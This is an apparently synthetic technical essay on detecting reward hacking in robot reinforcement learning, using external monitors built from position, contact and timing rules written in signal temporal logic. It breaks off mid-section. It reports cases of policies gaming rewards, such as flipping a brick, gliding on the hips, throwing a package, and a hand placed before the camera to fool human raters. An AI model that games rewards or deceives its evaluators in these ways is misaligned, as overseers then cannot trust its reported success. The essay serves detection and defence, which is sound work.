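# Detecting reward hacking in learned robot policies with external behavioural monitors

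## Reward hacking by robot policies and what an external monitor is

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula or a learned model scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's control program to increase the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the reward increases through behaviour that does not do the job the designers intended. An external behavioural monitor is a tool for detecting this from recordings of what the robot did. It uses only where things were, what touched what, and when, and does not use the reward or the success rate that the developers report.

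A simulated humanoid provides an example of what such a check can detect. The Farama Foundation describes the goal of the standard task as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. Designers commonly add a height cut-off, which ends the attempt when the torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues removed the cut-off, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. The humanoid fell over at once and then pushed itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, more or less gliding over the ground. This would not be apparent from its forward progress alone, but it is apparent from the share of time each foot spent touching the ground, which was near 0 for both feet, a value the researchers had thought unreachable.

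In this case, however, the team's algorithm used foot-contact time to tell gaits apart as it searched for as many different ones as it could find, so foot-contact time was not an outside check. Dharna and colleagues also classify the episode as a weakness of the environment rather than a flawed reward, because the search got its result by exploiting a constraint that nobody had enforced. They write that another of their cases, in which StarCraft II agents ran out of bounds so that the game's built-in AI took over the fighting, would have counted as reward hacking if the developers had responded with a penalty instead of changing the boundary. Because this distinction depends on the later fix, it is of little use to someone watching a recording, who sees the humanoid move without walking either way.

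### A pick-and-place task, part by part

One small task can illustrate most of the vocabulary. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines this task, in which a simulated robot arm has to grasp a red cube on a table and move it to a target position, which may be in mid-air.

The *policy* is the learned program that turns the robot's observations into actions. Here the observations include the gripper's pose, the target position and whether the gripper holds the cube. Actions differ from robot to robot. In the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a closely related task for a different arm, an action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close its fingers. The policy issues 25 actions a second. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt from start to finish. Both tasks limit a rollout to 50 steps by default, which is two seconds in the Farama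 version.

The *training reward* is the number that training raises. ManiSkill computes it afresh at every step:

$$r = [1-\tanh(5d_{\text{cube}})] + g + g\,[1-\tanh(5d_{\text{target}})] + p\,[1-\tanh(5v)]$$

Here $d_{\text{cube}}$ is the distance from the gripper to the cube in metres, $d_{\text{target}}$ is the distance from the cube to the target, and $v$ is the overall speed of the joints. $g$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target. Each bracket lies between 0 and 1, and the sum grows as the arm reaches the cube, grips it, carries it to the target and comes to rest. At any step that meets the conditions for success, the reward is 5 instead of the sum.

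Those conditions form the *success checker*, the rule that marks each rollout as a success or a failure and so determines the reported success rate. ManiSkill's checker requires the cube to be within 2.5 cm of the target and the joints to be nearly still. The program also checks whether the gripper is holding the cube, but uses the result in the reward and not in the success checker.

The target's height above the cube's starting position is random, from 0 to 30 cm, so in roughly one rollout in twelve it is low enough for a cube resting on the table to come within 2.5 cm of it. In those rollouts, an arm could push the cube along the table, stop, and collect both the success and the flat reward of 5 without grasping anything. The code does not show that any trained policy does this. People could also disagree about whether it is a failure, because the task description asks for a grasp but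 its list of success conditions does not. Neither the reward nor the checker can settle this, so someone has to write down the *intended task*, meaning what the designers want done and any limits on how, before anyone can say that a policy has missed it.

Such questions are easy to investigate using the *simulator state*, which consists of the exact poses, velocities and contact forces that a simulator holds at every step. If a policy shoves a cube, for example, the recorded heights show that the cube never left the table. Real sensors only estimate these quantities. According to a comment in ManiSkill's code, some people infer a grasp on real robots from whether the gripper can close fully, which is much less direct than reading the force between finger and cube.

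### Two formal definitions

Theorists describe the gap between reward and intended task with two reward functions. The *proxy* reward is the one used in training. The *true* reward is an imagined function that would score every behaviour exactly as the designers would want, though in practice nobody can write it down.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they present as the first formal definition. (Skalse and colleagues published it in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with "Gaming" for "Hacking" in the title.) Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under one function, with later rewards discounted, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same total under the other. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains a pair of policies $\pi$ and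 $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2. The proxy and the true reward rank these plans in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two cleaning plans are ranked in opposite orders, so the pair is not hackable.

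This definition covers what could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the route that optimisation takes through the possible policies, reasonably, because researchers understand that route poorly. This makes the definition strict. They prove that once the set includes every policy that may choose its actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is trivial, giving all policies the same value, or the two rank all policies alike. By that standard, practically every reward that an engineer writes for a robot is hackable, so knowing this gives the engineer no information about the particular policy that training produced.

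Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a recorded talk, names two things that an informal definition leaves open: what makes a reward function a reasonable proxy in the first place, and how badly a policy has to do before its behaviour counts as hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, answer both by bringing in a *base policy*, which stands for the ordinary behaviour that the designers had in view when they chose the reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for such a proxy, ends up with less true reward $R$ than the base policy had:

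$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars guide the flow of traffic. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. When it was optimised hard, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, a negative number based on total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

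Laidlaw and colleagues object that under the older definition a proxy is safe only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. This criticism holds for the full set of policies, but Skalse and colleagues also show that any finite set of policies admits less trivial safe pairs of proxy and true rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which restates the correlation-based definition for its own proofs, likewise describes that definition as less strict than the older one.

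This definition also has gaps, and they matter more for anyone inspecting robots. It needs a value for the true reward, which is available in a test environment but seldom elsewhere. It also sets its threshold on an average, so it can miss a bad habit that a policy picks up while improving overall. In a drawer-opening experiment in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), task success and openings of the wrong drawer rose together. If completing the task is the true reward, that policy does better than its starting point, so this definition would not count it as reward hacking.

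A more workable definition for robots therefore keeps the comparison with a starting policy but drops the average. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes a policy gain reward through behaviour that does not perform the intended task. Detecting it requires measuring how often that behaviour occurs.

### Credit and completion

Counting reward hacks requires sorting rollouts by whether the success checker marked them as successful and whether the robot did the intended task.

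| | Robot did the task | Robot did not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker gave credit** | true success | false success |
| **Checker gave no credit** | false rejection | honest failure |

In the cube task, an arm that grips the cube, carries it to the target and holds still there is a true success. If the designers require a grasp, the shoved cube is a false success. An arm that carries the cube to the target but is still trembling slightly when the 50 steps run out is a false rejection, if the designers did not care about the trembling. An arm that never reaches the cube is an honest failure, because the score reflects its poor performance.

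*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits the checkers of three simulated benchmarks. It calls a false success a "phantom success" and a false rejection a "silent failure". Other researchers use "silent failure" for the opposite error, so the phrase is best avoided. The benchmarks end a rollout at the first state the checker accepts, and Song and colleagues judge the robot on that state, regardless of what it might have done next.

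The table concerns the checker, while reward hacking concerns the training reward, which may be separate from the checker. In the drawer experiment, a learned model that scores camera images supplied the reward, while the simulator's own record determined success. A policy that chose the wrong drawer could therefore earn a high reward while the simulator correctly recorded a failure, which would be reward hacking without a false success. In ManiSkill's cube task, a false success is also reward hacking, because meeting the checker's conditions triggers the flat reward of 5.

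### Why one false success proves little

Calling a rollout reward hacking means claiming that optimising the reward made rollouts like it more frequent. A single recording cannot support that claim, however damning it looks. For example, a barely trained arm will occasionally knock a cube onto a target. The checker records a success even though the robot did not do the task, but this is not reward hacking, because optimisation did not make the behaviour more frequent.

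The obvious comparison is with the initial policy, from which training started. Luo and colleagues made this comparison. Their initial policy already failed by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1% of rollouts before any training on the learned reward, so only an increase over that rate can count as evidence against the reward.

But even an increase is ambiguous, because training changes many things at once. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that false successes rise from 4% of rollouts before training to 12% after it, while a policy trained on a correct reward, from the same starting point and for the same length of time, reaches 9%. Five of the eight points would then be due to training in general, perhaps because a more capable arm moves the cube more and so lands it on the target by accident more often. Only the remaining three points would be evidence about the flawed reward.

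Training a control policy on the correct reward is practical in simulation, where the simulator state can show whether the robot did the task. It is usually impractical on a physical robot, because the designers would have trained on a correct reward if they had had one. They can still compare the trained policy with the initial policy, which can establish that training raised the rate of the behaviour but is weaker evidence about why.

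The choice of denominator also matters when reporting the rate of false successes. Suppose that before training, 10% of a policy's rollouts are credited and half of those are false, while after training, 80% are credited and a quarter of those are false. False successes have halved as a share of credited rollouts but quadrupled as a share of all rollouts, from 5% to 20%. The share of all rollouts shows whether training made the behaviour more frequent.

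### The external monitor and its alternatives

An external behavioural monitor checks rollouts using positions, contacts and timing. It does not use the training reward or the reported score, or contribute to either. It is built from *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions on measured quantities. For the cube, one predicate might be that both fingers press on it with at least 1 newton, and another that it has risen clear of the table. A rollout that receives credit but meets neither predicate is worth flagging. For the humanoid, one rule would be enough, flagging any rollout in which the torso moves forward several metres without either foot touching the ground.

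The independence condition bars the monitor from reading the reward, because it would inherit the reward's flaws, and from feeding into the reward, because training would then push the policy to satisfy the monitor too. The monitor may still use the same simulator state as the checker. Song and colleagues run their repaired checkers alongside the originals, reading the state at every step where the original does and never changing it. Luo and colleagues sort drawer rollouts using joint and contact states that the learned reward never receives. Both methods label individual rollouts, and judging whether hacking occurred still requires comparing rates.

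Some monitors use the policy's internal features instead. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes one called SAFE. It attaches a small network to the internal features of a vision-language-action model (a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction) and raises an alarm when a running failure score passes a threshold. Such a monitor can give warning before anything has gone visibly wrong, which a monitor that only reads positions cannot do, but developers have to refit it for each policy. Another drawback for detecting reward hacking is that SAFE learns its score from rollouts with outcome labels. If those labels come from a flawed checker, false successes enter the training data as successes.

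Automated evaluators that score video need no access to the policy and no simulator. Liang and colleagues also call some of them "external" because they apply across policies, which is a broader use of the word than the one here. In a test on 1,117 videos of real robots, the best of 27 such evaluators ranked whole rollouts well enough to filter them. However, their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the rollout had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task, and none of the 27 signalled when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the outcome. Video can mislead human judges too. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared short clips of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object, and their choices set the reward. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping.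 Measuring the distance from hand to object, or the contact force, would have distinguished this from a real grasp. The developers instead added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A contact rule would have needed no camera, but someone would have had to write it for that task and know where the object was.

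## How rules on position, contact and timing are written

A rule for an external monitor starts as a sentence about the task, such as "the robot must grip the cube before lifting it". Someone then has to turn it into conditions on quantities that a simulator records at every step: where objects are, which of them touch and how hard, and when these things happen. Each kind of quantity is enough to detect some hacks, but many can be detected only by a rule that combines different kinds.

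### Positions and distances

An object's *pose* is its position and orientation. A monitor can compute heights, distances and tilt from poses, and speed from the change in pose between steps. Rules based on these quantities are often enough. In their audit of benchmark checkers, Song and colleagues staged a case in which a robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker tested only whether the mouse was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the robot had commanded both grippers to open. It gave credit while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. A single condition on the mouse's height would have caught this.

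However, an object's position does not show how it got there. *dm_control* (2020), which describes a collection of simulated control tasks, includes one that only requires a brick to be above a certain height. An arm could get the brick to that height, at least for a moment, by gripping it, wedging it up against something or flicking it into the air. Whether the method matters depends on the task. Another task in the collection is to lift a box too large for the gripper to grasp, so a rule that required a grasp would reject every correct rollout.

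### Contacts and forces

A simulator can also report which pairs of bodies are touching and the force between them. The pair matters as much as the force, because a finger touching a cube is a different event from a forearm touching it. Some hacks can be detected from the list of pairs alone. Song and colleagues describe a policy that had to click a bell. It lowered the gripper, stopped above the bell and received credit without touching it. Another policy received credit for holding a roller with one gripper when the instruction required two.

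A rule for detecting release needs to use measured force rather than the command sent to the gripper. The checker in the mouse task counted the command to open as a release while the fingers were still pressing on the mouse. The repaired version counts an object as held for as long as the gripper's links exert force on it.

Contact alone does not show where an object is. A brick leaning against the side of another touches it just as a stacked brick does, and a robot can grip a brick firmly without moving it. A rule for stacking therefore needs to check both contact and height.

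### Order, duration and persistence

Some outcomes can be judged only over time. A single frame cannot show that a robot shook a bottle, and Song and colleagues found a checker that gave credit once the robot had lifted the bottle 3 cm, with no shaking. They also staged a stack of three blocks that was already toppling when the checker accepted it. Their repaired checkers exclude such a stack by requiring the conditions to hold for one second.

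The order of events also matters, because two rollouts can contain the same heights and forces in a different sequence. If the fingers close on a brick and the brick then rises, the robot probably lifted it, but if the brick rises first, something else moved it.

Rules about time need a long enough recording. The audited benchmarks stop at the first accepted state, so the monitor's user has to keep the policy running past that point.

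### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for conditions of this kind. Its purpose, according to *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), was to monitor how real-valued signals behave over time. A signal here is any quantity that varies during the rollout, such as a force or a height. An STL rule is built from thresholds, such as "the force is at least 1 N", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Three further operators refer to a window of time:

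- *Always*: the condition holds at every moment in the window.
- *Eventually*: the condition holds at some moment in the window.
- *Until*: a second condition becomes true at some moment in the window, and the first condition holds at all times before that.

"Grip before lifting" then becomes "the brick stays on the table until the fingers grip it".

Published definitions of "until" differ on whether the first condition must still hold at the moment the second becomes true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires this, while *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) requires the first condition to hold only up to that moment. Under the stricter definition, no robot can satisfy "the fingers hold the brick until they have let go of it", because the fingers can't be holding the brick and have let go of it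 at the same time.

Besides a yes or no, STL gives each rule a number called its *robustness*, which is the margin by which the rollout meets or breaks the rule. A positive margin means that the rollout meets the rule and a negative one that it breaks it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the number as approximately how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed. Writing $\rho(\varphi,t)$ for the margin of rule $\varphi$ at time $t$, the main cases are:

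$$\begin{aligned}
\text{threshold:}\quad & \rho(f \ge c,\,t) = f(t) - c\\
\text{and:}\quad & \rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\,t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\text{always:}\quad & \rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')\\
\text{eventually:}\quad & \rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

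For an upper limit $c$ on $f(t)$, the threshold margin is $c - f(t)$. Negating a rule reverses the sign of its margin. When rules are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smallest of their margins, and when they are joined by "or", it is the largest.

Suppose a rule requires a contact force of at least 1 N and the simulator measures 0.2 N. The margin is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 N. Now suppose the rule requires at least 1 N from each of two fingers, and one presses with 3 N and the other with 0.2 N. The margins are +2 N and −0.8 N. Because the rule joins the two requirements with "and", its margin is the smaller one, −0.8 N. Averaging the two forces would give 1.6 N, which is above 1 N even though one finger presses too lightly.

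"Always" takes the smallest margin across moments, just as "and" takes the smallest margin across fingers. If the force is 1.5 N for a whole second except for one step at 0.2 N, the margin is again −0.8 N. The rule therefore detects brief lapses that an average could hide, but a brief measurement glitch will also break it.

The formulas for "always" and "eventually" follow from the one for "until", whose margin is

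$$\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t) = \max_{t'}\ \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t''<t'}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)$$

where both times lie in the window. In words, pick the moment $t'$ that suits the rollout best, then take the weakest margin up to that moment. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) defines "eventually $\varphi$" as "true until $\varphi$". A condition that is always true can never be the weakest, so only the maximum over $\rho(\varphi_2,t')$ remains. "Always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$", and reversing the sign twice turns the maximum into a minimum.

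These margins measure how far a quantity is from its limit, not how much time there was to spare. If a rule requires a brick to rest for one second, a brick that rests for 1.1 seconds can have the same margin as one that rests for five. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* therefore treats robustness in time as a separate measure.

*RTAMT* (2020) presents a tool that computes the margins automatically while the signals are still arriving. It distinguishes rules that refer only to the past from rules that refer to a limited period in the future. A live alarm has to wait before it can evaluate the second kind. For example, it can't check whether a brick rests for a second until that second is over. Recorded rollouts avoid this wait because they already contain the later signals.

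### Combining newtons and metres

The "and" formula takes the smallest margin, but the comparison is arbitrary when the margins have different units. If a grip exceeds its limit by 0.4 N and a lift exceeds its limit by 0.02 m, the minimum is 0.02, so the lift appears to have come closer to failing. Recording the same lift in centimetres changes its margin to 2 and the minimum to 0.4, so the grip appears to have come closer, even though the rollout is the same.

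Changing a margin's unit never changes its sign, so the yes-or-no verdict is unaffected. The choice of units does matter when ranking rollouts, looking for near misses or finding the weakest condition. Dividing each margin by a fixed amount in its own unit before combining them solves this. One option is to divide by the limit. With limits of 1 N for the grip and 3 cm for the lift, the grip's margin becomes 0.40 and the lift's becomes 0.67, so the grip came closer to failing in the sense that it exceeded its limit by a smaller fraction. Dividing by the typical measurement error would instead indicate how likely the verdict is to be wrong.

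Reward designers also have to combine quantities measured in different units. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write reward code for simulated robots and told it to convert every component to a value between 0 and 1 before adding them up. In one of the resulting rewards, a distance $d$ in metres becomes $e^{-d/0.25}$ and an angle $\theta$ in radians becomes $e^{-\theta/0.5}$. This works for a reward but would not work for a margin, because the converted values are never negative and so no longer show which side of the limit the robot was on.

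### A worked example: the flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each rollout lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. When the arm was rewarded only for finished stacks, it did not learn the task, because random movement is very unlikely to produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for partial progress, including 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. They wrote that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

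While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues wrote one version that measured the brick's height at the wrong point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify the point as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues mention this in one sentence, among several such surprises, and do not report how often it happened.

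Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as increasing with the height of the face. A reply in the comments on Krakovna's forum copy of *Specification gaming*, apparently from one of the authors, corrects this. The reward was a fixed bonus for getting the face above 3 cm. The arm stopped at flipping because stacking the upturned brick on the other one would have been harder and earned the same bonus.

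A monitor for this task could require at least two fingers to grip the brick before it rises. It could then require the arm to lift the brick clear of the table, bring it into contact with the lower brick and let go, and the brick to rest there for one second. This rule can be written as six conditions. The limits here are illustrative.

| Condition | Quantity measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| held | second-largest of the three finger forces on the brick | at least 1 N |
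| down | height of the brick's lowest point above the table | at most 0.5 cm |
| clear | height of the brick's lowest point above the table | at least 3 cm |
| touching | force between the two bricks | at least 0.1 N |
| free | largest finger force on the brick | at most 0.1 N |
| still | speed of the brick's fastest-moving corner | at most 1 cm/s |

The rule uses the second-largest finger force because it reaches 1 N exactly when at least two fingers, whichever two they are, press that hard. Height is measured at whatever point of the brick is lowest at the time, which avoids the mistake in the original reward. If the brick turns over, a different part becomes the lowest point, but it is still on the table.

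The full rule is:

$$\begin{aligned}
(\text{down}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{held})\ \wedge\ \Diamond\Big(&\text{held} \wedge \text{clear} \wedge \Diamond\big(\text{held} \wedge \text{touching}\\
&\wedge \Diamond\,\Box_{[0,\,1\,\text{s}]}(\text{touching} \wedge \text{clear} \wedge \text{free} \wedge \text{still})\big)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Each "eventually" is nested inside the one before it, which fixes the order. The brick must be held clear of the table. At that moment or later, it must touch the lower brick while still held. After that, it must rest on the lower brick for a full second with no finger touching it.

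The next table applies the rule to two invented rollouts, a successful stack and a flip. Both bricks are 4 cm high. Each margin is divided by its limit, so +0.60 means 60% better than required and −0.80 means 80% short.

| Part of the rule | Real stack | Margin | Flip | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp before the brick rises | two fingers press with 1.6 N while the brick's lowest point is still within 0.1 cm of the table | +0.60 | one finger levers the brick over; the second presses with only 0.2 N | −0.80 |
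| Lift while held | lowest point reaches 7 cm, grip 1.6 N | +0.60 | lowest point never exceeds 0.2 cm | −0.93 |
| Contact while held | 0.5 N between the bricks, grip 1.6 N | +0.60 | the bricks never touch | −1.00 |
| Release and one second of rest | lowest point at 4 cm, 0.3 N between the bricks, fingers at most 0.02 N, speed at most 0.4 cm/s | +0.33 | the brick lies still on the table, away from the other brick | −1.00 |
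| **Whole rule** | | **+0.33** | | **−1.00** |

The margin for rest in the real stack is the smallest of four numbers. The force between the bricks gives 0.3/0.1 − 1 = 2, the height gives 4/3 − 1 = 0.33, the fingers give 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8 and the speed gives 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. The margin for rest is therefore 0.33. This is also the smallest margin among the rule's four parts, so it is the margin of the whole rule.

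The flawed reward would have given 0.25 in both rollouts. The bottom face reaches 7 cm in the real stack and ends at 4 cm in the flip, so both heights exceed the 3 cm threshold.

The separate margins are more informative than the total. Popov and colleagues also saw an arm fail to stack the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. An arm that held the brick in the air would also score −1.00 on the whole rule, but it would pass the grasping and lifting parts and fail the contact part, which would distinguish it from a flip.

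A more serious weakness of the total is that an arm that never moves also scores −1.00, although it has hacked nothing. Every failure breaks a rule that describes the intended task, whether or not the policy hacked the reward, so finding the failures that were rewarded requires checking the reward as well. One could instead write a rule for the hack itself, such as "eventually the brick is upside down with its lowest point on the table", which the flip triggers but the motionless arm does not. However, writing this rule requires already knowing about the flip, whereas the rule for the intended task also catches unforeseen hacks, provided they skip a required step.

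The flip can be detected from the brick's pose alone. Krakovna and colleagues suggest two conditions that the original specification lacked: the top face has to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face has to line up with the top of the lower brick. A flipped brick fails the first condition. Rules on contact and timing are needed for other shortcuts, because an arm that holds the brick in position without ever letting go would meet both pose conditions, and so would a brick that is about to slide off.

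The six-condition rule could also borrow the orientation test, because it would otherwise accept a brick placed upside down on the other. The rule cannot show that the bricks have locked together either. The toy bricks in *dm_control* snap together when they are aligned and pressed, but one task there gives the maximum reward without the snap. Whoever writes the monitor has to find out whether the designers want the bricks to snap together.

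### Limits on how the robot does the task

The rule requires the bricks to touch while the arm still holds the upper one, which forbids dropping the brick into place. Designers who want to forbid drops need this condition because the bricks end up in the same positions whether the upper one is dropped or placed. If drops are acceptable, the condition should be removed, since it would flag acceptable rollouts.

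A simulated humanoid that had to deliver a package shows how much can depend on the way these rules are written. The instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The success checker tested only whether the package's centre was within 10 cm of the target horizontally, and the rollout ended as soon as it was. Lee and colleagues, writing in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, compared several ways of producing a reward for this task, including Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes reward code and revises it using numerical statistics from training. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target. According to a figure caption, the humanoid trained on the human-written reward also kicked or threw the package, but according to the main text, it reached the package and failed to deliver it.

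The constants in the simulation code make the package an 80 cm cube with a mass of about 2.6 kg, light enough that throwing it is plausible. The checker could not have flagged a throw, because a package flying through the target zone is within 10 cm of the target horizontally for at least a moment.

A monitor could require that the package stay where it started until both hands press on it, and that both hands keep pressing until it arrives. A throw breaks this rule because the hands lose contact before the package arrives, and a kick breaks it because a foot moves the package instead of the hands. A limit on the package's height would catch the throw but miss a kick that slid the package along the floor. If the designers also want the push to be gentle, someone has to choose a maximum speed, because the instruction does not give one.

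The wording of the instruction matters just as much. Lee and colleagues' own method adds a model that watches videos of the rollouts and suggests corrections to the reward. Early in its search, the method produced a humanoid that succeeded every time by leaning its torso against the package. The short instruction requires contact without naming a body part, so a rule that follows it word for word would accept the leaning. A longer version in the paper's appendix specifies both hands, and a rule based on that version would reject it.

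Lee and colleagues measured the problem by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well the behaviour in five videos of each policy matched the instruction. The leaning humanoid had a success rate of 1.0 but a rating of 0.30 out of 1. Later versions of the reward raised the rating to 0.68. These ratings are a model's judgement of the videos, and no one reports the force on either hand. A contact rule would have measured the share of time both hands were pressing.

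The correction to the reward also shows why measured contact is better than inferred contact. The robot interface given to the language model listed hand positions but no contact forces, so the model wrote a "contact" score based on how close each hand was to the centre of the package's rear face. A hand hovering 2 cm behind the centre scores about 0.89 without touching anything, while a hand pressing firmly on the same face 30 cm to one side scores about 0.22. The reward correctly takes the smaller of the two hands' scores, as STL would for "and", so one well-placed hand cannot make up for the other, but the scores still measure distance rather than contact.

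### Hand-written rules and learned detectors

All of these rules depend on someone anticipating what matters. An older proposal avoids this by having the monitor learn what acceptable behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test the idea. They had found that reward hacking can appear suddenly as policies become more capable. In a traffic simulation similar to the one described earlier, only the larger policies held cars back on the slip road to keep the average speed high. Pan and colleagues argued that extrapolating from earlier policies would miss such sudden changes.

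Their detectors start from a *trusted policy*, one that people have verified to perform acceptably. The detector runs the unknown policy and pauses at regular intervals. At each pause it compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to the possible actions in that situation. One of the measures they used is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions $P$ and $Q$, which they define as

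$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int\big(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\big)^2$$

The distance between the policies is 0 when they would act identically and 1 when they would never choose the same action. The detector then takes the mean or range of the distances over the rollout and marks the policy as suspect if the result is high.

Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on 74 policies from four traffic tasks and one simulation of pandemic policy. None of the tasks involved a robot arm or a walking robot. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspect than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best results were close to 89%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the pandemic task, a detector that averaged its distances scored 45%, while the one that used the range scored 88%. Perhaps the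 bad policies there differed from the trusted one only at a few decisive moments, which an average would dilute. On three of the traffic tasks, however, the range detector did worse than the averaging detectors. All of these percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

Such a detector can respond to a trick that nobody foresaw, which a hand-written rule can do only if the trick happens to break it. But the detector only measures how a policy differs from a trusted one, so it can also flag a policy that has found a better way to stack bricks. It needs a trusted policy and access to the action probabilities of the policy under test, so it is not an external monitor in the sense used here. It also gives one score for a whole policy, so unlike the brick rule, it does not identify which rollouts went wrong or what the robot failed to do.

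Some later detectors don't need a trusted policy. SAFE, described earlier, uses labelled rollouts instead, and video evaluators such as the one Lee and colleagues used compare a recording with the written instruction. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, FailBench, on which the best detector of this kind reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of successes and failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

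A learned detector can pick out unusual rollouts for a person to watch. Once the person recognises a trick, they can write a rule with a few conditions on position, contact and timing to search every other rollout for it.

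## Keeping the monitor independent of the reward and the reported score

A monitor can ignore the reward and the reported score and still repeat their mistakes, for example because one person wrote both programs or because both rely on the same camera. Independence therefore involves four separate requirements:

- *Data*: the monitor reads neither the reward nor the success flag.
- *Measurement*: the monitor does not rely on the signal that the reward relies on.
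- *Authorship*: the monitor's rules come from the task instruction, not from the reward code.
- *Use*: nobody uses the monitor's output to train the policy, to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) or to redesign the reward.

### Data

Even if the monitor's inputs exclude the reward and the success flag, other recorded quantities can carry the same information. In ManiSkill's cube task, for example, the policy's observations and the reward use the same grasp test. A monitor that used the test's result instead of the finger forces would share any error in the test.

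The length of a recording can also reveal the success flag. If a benchmark stops each rollout at the first state the checker accepts, a short recording is one that the checker accepted, and a monitor rule based on duration could amount to a copy of the flag. Running every rollout for the full time removes this information.

A monitor's categories can also depend on success. In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure when the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and opens the middle one less than 54 mm. A robot that opens both drawers counts as a success, so it is not counted as a wrong-object failure. They therefore also counted every rollout in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm, whatever else happened. After training on the learned reward, this wider count rose by 4.8 percentage points more than the narrower one.

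Finding false successes requires comparing the monitor's verdicts with the success flag. This does not compromise the monitor as long as it produces its verdicts first.

### Measurement: the hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network then learned a reward that accounted for their choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the learned rewards summed over the two clips, the model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

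$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If people prefer one kind of clip to another in 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting reward model gives the preferred kind ln 9, or about 2.2, more reward. The reward therefore depends on what the clips appear to show.

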